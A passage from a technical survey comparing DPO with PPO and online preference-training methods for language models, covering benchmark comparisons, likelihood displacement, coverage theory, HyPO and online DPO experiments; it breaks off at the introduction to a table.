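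IPO made little difference when developers tried it on language models. Lambert wrote in December that programmers had added it to Hugging Face's TRL library and to the original DPO code, and that early results were very similar to DPO's. Sharma's win rates for DPO, IPO and cDPO were also similar. These were informal tests, and Sharma is one of DPO's authors. Still, if infinite reward gaps were seriously harming ordinary runs, IPO and cDPO should have done better than DPO, because both remove those gaps. Perhaps DPO runs were short enough to avoid the problem, or perhaps win rates on prompts similar to the training data don't reveal it. The tests don't show whether a separate reward model helps, because none of the three methods has one.

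### Starling and HelpSteer

Two new models did offer some evidence on that question, and in both cases reinforcement learning came out ahead of DPO.

Starling is a 7-billion-parameter chat model from researchers at UC Berkeley. Its preference data came from AI feedback and, according to The Decoder, comprised 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. The developers trained a reward model on this data and then optimised the policy with online reinforcement learning. They found that several such methods, including PPO, worked about equally well once tuned, and they released a model trained with one of them, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment. According to the model card *Starling LM 7B alpha* on Hugging Face, it scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, compared with 7.81 for the starting model. A preliminary DPO run did not significantly improve on the starting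 model.

The developers' explanation weakens this result as evidence against DPO. Their starting model, OpenChat 3.5, had already gone through another form of offline preference training. DPO may have had little left to add, whereas sampling new responses and scoring them with a good reward model gave the model something new to learn from. The developers suggested using offline methods such as DPO first and online reinforcement learning afterwards. The result is therefore better evidence about what to do after offline training than about which method is better from the same starting point.

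NVIDIA's comparison was closer to a direct test. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote *HelpSteer* mainly to show the value of a new dataset for SteerLM, a method that trains a model to produce responses with given ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. As baselines, they trained Llama 2 70B with PPO and with DPO, starting both from the same supervised fine-tuned model. PPO's reward model had 13 billion parameters.

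| Model | Preference data | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 6.29 | 0.493 |
| DPO | Helpful and Harmless | 6.94 | 0.502 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 |
| PPO | Helpful and Harmless | 7.21 | 0.504 |

MT-Bench covers eight kinds of task, from role play to coding, so it comes closer to general use than the summarisation tests did. With the same preference data, PPO scored 0.27 points higher than DPO. Each score is an average over 160 prompts, so if individual ratings typically vary by 2 or 3 points, chance would shift each average by about 0.2. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the two methods scored almost the same. Human ratings could have helped to show which method was better, but Wang and colleagues did not include the DPO models in their human evaluation.

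The training settings also differed a lot. DPO's learning rate was 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr and Tülu 2, and Lambert singled this out as high. The KL penalty was 0.2 for DPO and 0.005 for PPO, so DPO's objective penalized departures from the reference policy 40 times as heavily, and the two objectives had different optimal policies. Wang and colleagues also picked PPO's best checkpoint using held-out prompts but trained DPO for a fixed single pass through the data.

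Lambert said the NVIDIA result gave PPO a slight edge and was useful but not conclusive. Besides commenting on the learning rate, he noted that nobody in the open-source community had got strong performance out of these datasets. He argued that most evidence in such a young, empirical field is inconclusive, and that researchers needed many direct comparisons with shared code and detailed settings. He expected real answers to take at least another six months. His May 2024 slides are less cautious and list SteerLM and Starling as models showing that reinforcement learning outperforms DPO.

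The evidence for DPO also had problems. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of pairs rated by GPT-4, and their main chat evaluations also used GPT-4 as the judge. Lambert thought this could count as a subtle form of contamination. He also reported that DPO had badly hurt both models on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test. Critics would expect that kind of drop in general use, but without a PPO model trained on the same data, nobody could say whether the lack of a reward model caused it.

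### Four readings of the objection

"DPO lacks a reward model" can mean several things, and each calls for a different test.

The objection might mean that DPO's reward has the wrong form, because it is a sum over tokens rather than one score for the whole response. The two kinds of reward could agree on the training pairs and still disagree on new ones. Researchers can check this without training another policy, by testing both kinds of reward on pairs that neither was trained on. The argument about infinite gaps is not relevant to this reading, because fitting one-sided labels requires an infinite gap with either kind of reward.

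Another possibility is that DPO suffers because no reward model scores fresh samples during training. This was Ammanabrolu's complaint, and Starling's developers offered a similar explanation for their result. Online DPO can test this because it keeps DPO's loss but applies it to new responses labelled by a reward model. If this closes the gap with PPO, the loss was not the problem. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) instead trains an explicit reward model and distils its scores into the policy using a fixed set of responses, without sampling from the current policy.

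The trouble could also be that one network has to both judge and generate responses, which is the concern behind Lambert's first question. With two networks, developers can stop training the reward model early and still optimise the policy fully, or make the two models different sizes, as OpenAI and NVIDIA did. Stopping DPO early halts both kinds of learning. Azar and colleagues' point about underfitting is part of this explanation. IPO and cDPO show that a different loss can supply some of the missing regularisation, so a proper test of this explanation needs a well-regularised version of DPO.

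Finally, developers who skip the reward model lose a component that they could check against human choices before training any policy on it, reuse for several policies, or combine with other signals, such as the result of a code test. DPO's implicit reward allows some of this, but computing each score requires running two networks. Losing the reward model could hinder development substantially even if DPO and PPO produced equally good models from the same pairs, and a benchmark comparison of the finished models would not show this.

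## 2024: DPO and PPO trained on the same data

Two direct comparisons of the kind Lambert had called for appeared in April and June 2024, and PPO outperformed DPO in both. Its lead on general benchmarks was less than a point, but on competitive programming PPO improved the model while DPO made it much worse.

### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang, Lambert and colleagues ran the comparison closest to general use. Starting from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 2 13B, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and took PPO's prompts from them. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, but Chatbot Arena, a set of volunteers' votes comparing chatbots, had only 20,465.

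They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives the average over all six categories and PPO's lead over DPO in five of them. In the sixth, factual knowledge, their scores never differed by more than 0.7 points.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
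| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.1 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, and its mean lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant in a paired test. However, more than half of that lead comes from the safety scores after training on Chatbot Arena, which were 67.3 for the DPO model and 79.4 for the PPO model. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead on safety by an average of 0.2 points. If the two models had tied on safety after training on Chatbot Arena, PPO's overall lead would have been 0.3 points.

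That cell is also hard to count as a success for PPO, because the starting model scored 91.8 on safety and both methods lowered that score. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO may have followed those preferences less closely.

The pattern is similar on Nectar. DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the starting model and lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 and coding by 0.5. DPO seems to have changed the model more. Its KL penalty was a fifth of PPO's (0.01 against 0.05), and it made three passes through the data while PPO made one, so some of the gap may reflect how far each policy moved from the starting model. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one Rafailov and colleagues made on film reviews, would help settle this. The UltraFeedback results don't fit this explanation, though, because PPO did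 better there in every category except safety, where it trailed by 0.1.

PPO's advantage is most consistent in coding, where it led on all five datasets and never fell below the starting model's 45.1, whereas DPO fell below it on three. This may be the most relevant result in the table, because a general-purpose assistant has to keep its existing skills while it learns people's preferences. PPO's lead in reasoning comes mostly from Nectar. PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on maths and reasoning problems, which Ivison and colleagues think could explain the better scores.

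Gaps of 0.1 or 0.3 between two averages mean little, because a second PPO run on UltraFeedback, with what the paper describes as the same set-up, scored 61.7 rather than 62.2.

### Better data and larger reward models

The choice of data mattered much more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on each of 14 datasets, and their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on the best one, UltraFeedback, improved both truthfulness and instruction following by more than 8 points over the starting model. UltraFeedback rates several aspects of each response and also gives an overall score. Picking the chosen and rejected responses by the average of the aspect ratings, rather than by the overall score, raised the DPO model's average by 0.7 points, as much as PPO gained over DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also held DPO training fixed, and found that a curated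 mixture could outperform larger individual datasets.

PPO improved only a little with a better reward model, although one might expect a large gain if DPO's weakness is its lack of a reward model. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. PPO also used a lighter KL penalty with the larger reward model, so these gains may not come from the reward model alone.

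The larger reward model was clearly better in direct tests. When it picked the best of 16 responses from the starting model, the average on a subset of the benchmarks rose by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. Most of that advantage didn't carry over to the policy trained with it. A 13B reward model trained on about 260,000 pairs from several datasets also beat the original in direct tests, but the resulting policy was slightly worse (61.6).

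Ivison and colleagues also tested whether PPO benefits from unlabelled prompts by replacing some of the UltraFeedback prompts with an equal number of maths and coding prompts. The average fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.9 with the 13B reward model and from 62.8 to 62.4 with the 70B one.

Extra prompts helped in a narrower setting. With the 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts from outside UltraFeedback, perhaps because it scored the answers badly. So a reward model's ability to score any prompt seems useful only on prompts where its scores are reliable.

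PPO also scored higher than DPO on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, averaging 64.9 to DPO's 64.1. The paper's text states that DPO did better, but its table shows the reverse. With a 70B reward model, PPO averaged 65.8. The extra prompts lowered PPO's average on this model to 58.9.

### Dialogue and competitive programming

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much larger gaps. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with both methods, using a β of 0.1 for each. A reward model not used in training gave the DPO model an average score of 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718, compared with 0.532 for the starting model. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the GPT-4 result is weak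 evidence on its own.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety, DPO came close to PPO on safety only after Xu and colleagues changed both the starting model and the training data. When the starting model had been fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, 55.4% of the DPO model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful.

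The programming tests used Code Llama models and two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test case, and PPO used a reward of 10 for correct programs and 0 for all others. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, a form of online DPO. In each round, the model writes new programs, the test cases label them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The table shows the share of problems the 34B model solved. It had five attempts per problem on APPS. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 after checking them on public tests.

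| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The model trained with plain DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset wrote many meaningless snippets. The lack of a learnt reward model can't explain this failure, because PPO didn't have one in this experiment either. Both PPO and iterative DPO got their feedback from the test cases, which Xu and colleagues call nearly perfect.

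PPO needed careful tuning to reach these figures. With batches of 64, the first version solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. It improved after Xu and colleagues standardised the training signal within each batch, raised the batch size to 512 and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. With a moving reference policy, PPO no longer optimises quite the same objective as DPO. With the 7B model, even tuned PPO did not beat supervised fine-tuning. On dialogue, though, untuned PPO scored 0.706, well ahead of DPO.

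### Responses that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can end up favouring responses absent from its training data. In an extreme case of the earlier example, annotators compare only A with B. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.082, B 0.018 and C, the worst response, 0.900 then has the same DPO loss as the best policy.

PPO's KL penalty would count against this policy, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.15, compared with 0.19 for the best policy.

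Xu and colleagues go further and prove that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model also minimises DPO's loss, while DPO's loss has some minimisers that PPO can't reach. But in their counter-example, PPO can't reach DPO's policy because the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every response some probability. In the example above, C starts at 0.2, and PPO would also arrive at 0.900 if the reward model scored C 3.3 points above A, which the labels don't rule out.

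A sensible reward model probably wouldn't make such a large error. If it placed C halfway between A and B, PPO's best policy would give C a probability of 0.166, slightly less than the reference policy does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safe from unseen responses, and the practical question is how often each method goes wrong.

In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model scored some unseen responses too highly, and that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's KL penalty kept the probabilities of unseen responses low despite the reward model's errors.

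### Likelihood displacement

Both A and B have lost probability in the policy that favours C. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even as the loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on a test set, whose pairs the model hadn't trained on.

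Any harm from this depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on single prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the answer kept its meaning. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

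The cause lies in how the network represents tokens. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its score before normalisation is $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, where $h$ is the model's internal state after reading the prompt. A DPO step on a one-token pair pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. If we ignore changes to the token vectors themselves, the score of every token changes in proportion to

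$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number measuring how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". The direction for "No" over "Never" is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The scores change by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The loss falls because "No" has risen relative to "Never", but "Yes" has risen relative to both. The two negative answers are so similar that the difference between them points towards the positive one.

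The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training instead reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

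The models generated these pairs themselves, so data written by other models can't be the only cause. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representation prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly trains the model to give the chosen response a higher probability, also prevented it but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

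Displacement may also explain the meaningless code in Xu and colleagues' experiment, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can look very similar. Large datasets could worsen displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that an update on one pair also affects similar responses in other pairs, which could lower the probability of a response that annotators chose.

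Still, Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so displacement may often be harmless there. Their experiments show a way DPO can fail. But because they compare different data and losses for direct preference training, rather than DPO with PPO, they don't show that a reward model is the best remedy.

### A basic limitation or a minor difference?

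The case that DPO has a basic limitation is that PPO beat it on all five of Ivison and colleagues' datasets and on both base models, and that DPO's failures were severe. DPO did worst where the starting model was a poor match for the preference data, and a general-purpose assistant will get many prompts that its preference data don't cover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, recommends DPO when the preference data are good and diverse, and PPO when the data's coverage is limited or the model needs to explore beyond the data.

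That advice fits the theory, but the survey also cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO on high-quality data, which their results don't support. PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, and its lead was no larger on any other dataset.

The difference looks smaller in later comparisons that used the same data. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from a model with an average score of 55.7. Neither plain DPO, which scored 55.2, nor two PPO runs, which scored 54.5 and 55.5, improved on that model. A version of DPO that adjusts for response length scored 57.3 with its best settings and 46.8 with its worst. Reducing its training from three passes to one, with the other settings unchanged, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. Tuning DPO therefore changed the score by much more than the gap between DPO and PPO, although this version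 of DPO had six runs and PPO only two.

The Tülu 3 developers later ran a closer comparison, training a reward model on one of their DPO mixtures and using the same prompts for PPO. PPO's average was comparable but slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two nodes, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in node-hours. They hadn't tuned the reward model and thought PPO could well improve with more work, but they chose DPO for preference training because it needed less compute. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, also reports that PPO with a trained reward model gave no improvement over DPO. The Bielik team settled on DPO-Positive, which targets likelihood displacement by penalising any fall in the probability of the chosen response.

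PPO can also vary a lot between runs. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained models for and against helpfulness and combined the resulting weight changes into a single vector. Across three random seeds, the vectors trained with DPO had an average similarity to each other of 0.999, compared with 0.257 for PPO, where 1 means that they point the same way. The PPO vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better, though they made the model overcautious. This variation is a reason to distrust a one-point gap between single PPO and DPO runs, although similarity in weights doesn't directly measure similarity in behaviour.

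For a broad assistant trained on good preference data, DPO seems to trail PPO by about a point, and careful tuning can remove or reverse that gap. DPO's much larger failures on code and safety came from settings where the data were a poor fit for the model or the two responses in a pair were too similar.

### A reward model and fresh samples together

Even a large and reliable lead for PPO wouldn't show that DPO is weaker because it lacks a reward model. Ivison and colleagues used the same labelled pairs for both methods, but PPO also used a reward model and fresh samples. These work together, since sampling reveals that the policy has started to produce response C and the reward model estimates how good C is.

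It can also be hard to ensure that DPO and reward-model training use the same labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), training the reward model on helpfulness ratings and then on preference pairs raised its accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 92.7% to 93.7%. A policy trained against that reward model benefits from ratings that DPO on the pairs alone doesn't use.

Xu and colleagues' programming results suggest that fresh samples and PPO's way of learning from them can matter a great deal even without a learnt reward model. Their dialogue results are harder to interpret. Iterative DPO, which trained on new responses labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678 compared with plain DPO's 0.611, closing about 60% of the gap to PPO. But this change, too, introduced the reward model and the new responses together, so their effects can't be separated.

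## 2024 to 2025: is the gap due to the reward model or to fresh samples?

Researchers can separate the effects of PPO's reward model and its fresh samples by adding one or both to DPO without changing DPO's loss. Such experiments between December 2023 and June 2025 suggest that the loss is not the main problem. DPO does about as well as reinforcement learning when it trains on fresh samples labeled by a good judge, but good labels help less when the samples are out of date.

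### Labels for new responses and new prompts

A reward model can score responses that aren't in the preference pairs, both to the same prompts and to new ones. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) measured the benefit of each kind of scoring on synthetic problems with a known true reward. A "prompt" was one number or a list of 50 numbers, and a "response" was one of 4 or 10 options.

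They compared DPO with a two-stage method that fitted a reward model to the same pairs and then optimised the policy over every possible response. A second version of this method also used ten unlabelled prompts per preference pair. The table shows how far each policy's average reward fell short of the best possible, so lower is better.

| Problem | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
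|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, shared features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear models, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

With shared features, DPO and two-stage training should be equivalent, so the small differences in the first row probably arise because training stopped short of the optimum.

In the second row, the policy used different features from the reward model and could no longer represent the reward model's best policy. DPO still chose well for prompts near those in the preference data, but it did worse than the two-stage method on other prompts because the two-stage method also optimised the policy on responses that nobody had compared.

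Extra prompts made a big difference only for the neural networks, and two new prompts per pair (0.197) were nearly as good as ten (0.186). These results look more encouraging than Ivison and colleagues' results with extra maths and coding prompts. But in the synthetic problems the extra prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the reward model never scored an unfamiliar kind of task.

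Li and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a policy's shortfall into three sources of error. The learnt reward may be wrong ($\varepsilon_r$), the training data may contain too few prompts ($\varepsilon_s$), or they may contain too few responses to each prompt ($\varepsilon_a$). Without a KL penalty, the shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$ for the two-stage method and $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$ for a method that uses only the responses in the preference data. Using a reward model to score more text can reduce the last two errors, but not errors in the learnt reward. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the two-stage method is always better. DPO also needs a KL penalty ($\beta > 0$), so strictly the second limit applies to a simplified relative of it.

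### Coverage, and why the KL penalty needs fresh samples

Coverage has so far meant, loosely, that the preference pairs include the sort of responses a policy might give. Song and colleagues define it exactly. If the responses in the pairs come from the reference policy, they cover a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

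*Global* coverage means that one constant $C$ works for every possible policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on a single response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. *Local* coverage requires the constant to work only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives some bad response a probability of one in a million. Global coverage then requires a $C$ of at least a million. But a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.19, the same as for the best policy in the earlier three-response example, can give that response a probability of at most about 2%. This is about 21,000 times the reference policy's probability, which is still a large ratio but much smaller than a million.

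Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall of either method is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learnt reward on responses from the reference policy. $C$ is the global constant for DPO and the local constant, which is never larger, for two-stage training.

Two-stage training gets the better guarantee because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The policy in the earlier example had a perfect DPO loss but gave C, the worst response, a probability of 0.900. Each sample of C adds $\log(0.9/0.2) = 1.5$ to the average that makes up the KL divergence, and these samples count for more of the average as the policy writes C more often. DPO's loss has no term for C, so its $\beta$ controls only the ratio between A and B.

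This protection requires the reward model's scores to have a limit. If they all lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the two-stage policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that gave C an unlimited score would make PPO fail too, but developers usually clip or normalise the scores. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit, because training can make the log-ratio arbitrarily large.

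The guarantee is quite loose at realistic settings, though. With scores between −3 and 3 and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the limit on the KL divergence is 300, which a policy could reach by making every token in a 100-token response about 20 times as probable. The proof that DPO can fail completely, like Xu and colleagues' counter-example, relies on a response with a reference probability of exactly zero. In a real language model, the equivalent is a response so rare that $C$ is enormous.

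### Fresh samples without labels

If DPO falls short partly because nothing restrains C, fresh samples could help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on samples from the current policy. HyPO needs no reward model or value function.

In the three-response example, many policies have the right ratio of A to B. A very light penalty of this kind picks the one that gives C a probability of 0.215. This is much better than 0.900, but the best policy gives C only 0.042. The penalty keeps C near its starting probability of 0.2, and only a label or a reward model could show that C is worse than the others.

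HyPO improved on DPO in practice. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a GPT-4-judged win rate of 50.5% with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers with a strong baseline's and corrects for length, the starting model won 26.0% of comparisons, DPO 28.4% and HyPO 30.7%.

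So part of DPO's weakness comes simply from the lack of fresh samples. Song and colleagues note that PPO still has a higher win rate on Reddit summaries. A likely reason is that PPO also learns which of its new responses are good.

### Online DPO with an AI judge

Online DPO gives the policy that information without changing the loss. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used online DPO to train a small model, PaLM 2-XS. At each step the policy wrote two responses to a prompt, a larger model (PaLM 2-L) chose the better one, and the DPO loss updated the policy on that pair. Instead of training a reward model, they gave PaLM 2-L a written prompt to compare the responses, once in each order so that position would not matter.

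For comparison, they trained the same starting model with offline DPO on existing human preferences. Human raters then compared the two.

| Task | Preferred online DPO | Tie | Preferred offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On Reddit summaries, offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 training steps, while online DPO kept improving. Raters also compared both with two models trained by reinforcement learning, one using a reward model trained on human preferences and the other using one trained on AI preferences. They picked online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, the human-preference model's 6%, and the AI-preference model's 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but raters still scored them higher than other models' summaries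 of similar length.

These gaps are large, but fresh samples don't fully explain them. The online model learnt from the judgements of PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, while the offline model learnt from human labels. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models providing the judgements, and used Gemini Pro to compare the results with offline DPO.

| Judge during online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
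|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, although human raters scored the two models about the same (3.41 and 3.46 out of 5). On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy with the smallest judge beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. Fresh samples can therefore help less than good human labels on old responses, and how much they help depends on which judge labels them.

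Guo and colleagues also tested DPO's loss separately from the source of the preference labels. They used the reward model from the reinforcement learning run on AI preferences to label pairs for online DPO. The resulting policy outperformed the one trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, which is the opposite of what should have happened if DPO's loss were the weak part. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgements. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reward model may not have generalised as the policy changed, since they didn't update it during training.

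These experiments all used test prompts similar to the training prompts, as Guo and colleagues point out, so they don't show how well online DPO would do on the unfamiliar tasks that a general-purpose assistant receives.

### The same responses in a different order

The offline and online policies in that comparison learnt from different judges. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They first trained a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for people, then used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena votes.

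Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses as the policy generated them. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss, which is close to DPO's. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which should have favoured the offline policy. At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

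This is surprising because the preference model was trained only on the same pairs as the offline policy, so online training had no new information about people's preferences. (Swamy and colleagues later proposed that the gap arises because judging is easier than writing.) Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the gap.

One possible explanation was that online training sees a wider range of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from the online run, along with the preference model's labels, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run almost exactly, but training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets.

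This is the most direct evidence that timing matters. The shuffled run had an explicit preference model, but its labels often concerned responses that the policy was unlikely to write at that point in training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples only need to be roughly up to date.

Another possible reason for the gap was that the offline datasets contained poor responses. Tang and colleagues had the fully trained online policy write new pairs and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised fine-tuned model, even though the responses were much better and the labels were the best available. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better. So offline training seems to depend more on how closely the responses resemble what the policy already writes than on how good they are.

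They also checked whether offline policies do worse because they are poor at telling good responses from bad ones. Within the offline runs, a policy's accuracy at this was only weakly related to its win rate. Offline policies predicted preferences on the original pairs better than online policies did, but wrote worse responses.

The choice of loss did make some difference. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the other. Online training still led, except on Chatbot Arena, but with this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Perhaps freshness matters more when a loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses, because doing so achieves little if the policy no longer produces them.

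*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods. It classes both sampling from the current policy and pushing down rejected responses as "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on some of the good responses rather than spreading it over all of them. Song and colleagues read its results as evidence that the two techniques bring separate benefits, so developers should combine them. However, according to Tang and colleagues, the paper finds no clear gain from fresh samples when the responses with the highest reward already lie within the offline data.

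Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between offline and online training shrank slowly with policy size, while the gap between shuffled online data and online training shrank much faster on two of the three tasks. This suggests that for larger policies, the choice of responses and labels may explain more of the online advantage, and their exact order may explain less.

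Chatbot Arena was often the exception. Shuffled data came much closer to online training there, and the offline and online policies performed similarly at 3 billion parameters. Chatbot Arena is the dataset closest to general use, so the large gaps on summarisation may overstate how much a broad assistant would gain from fresh samples. Tang and colleagues didn't study how the policies generalise to new prompts.

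### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the freshness of the samples in finer steps. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, within each task, scored responses the same way for every method. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a program checked the final answers to maths problems.

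For offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training. *Semi-online* DPO falls between offline and online DPO: the copy of the policy that generated the responses received the latest weights only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The comparison also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average instead of training a value function.

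The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems, then results on two chat benchmarks. An older version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

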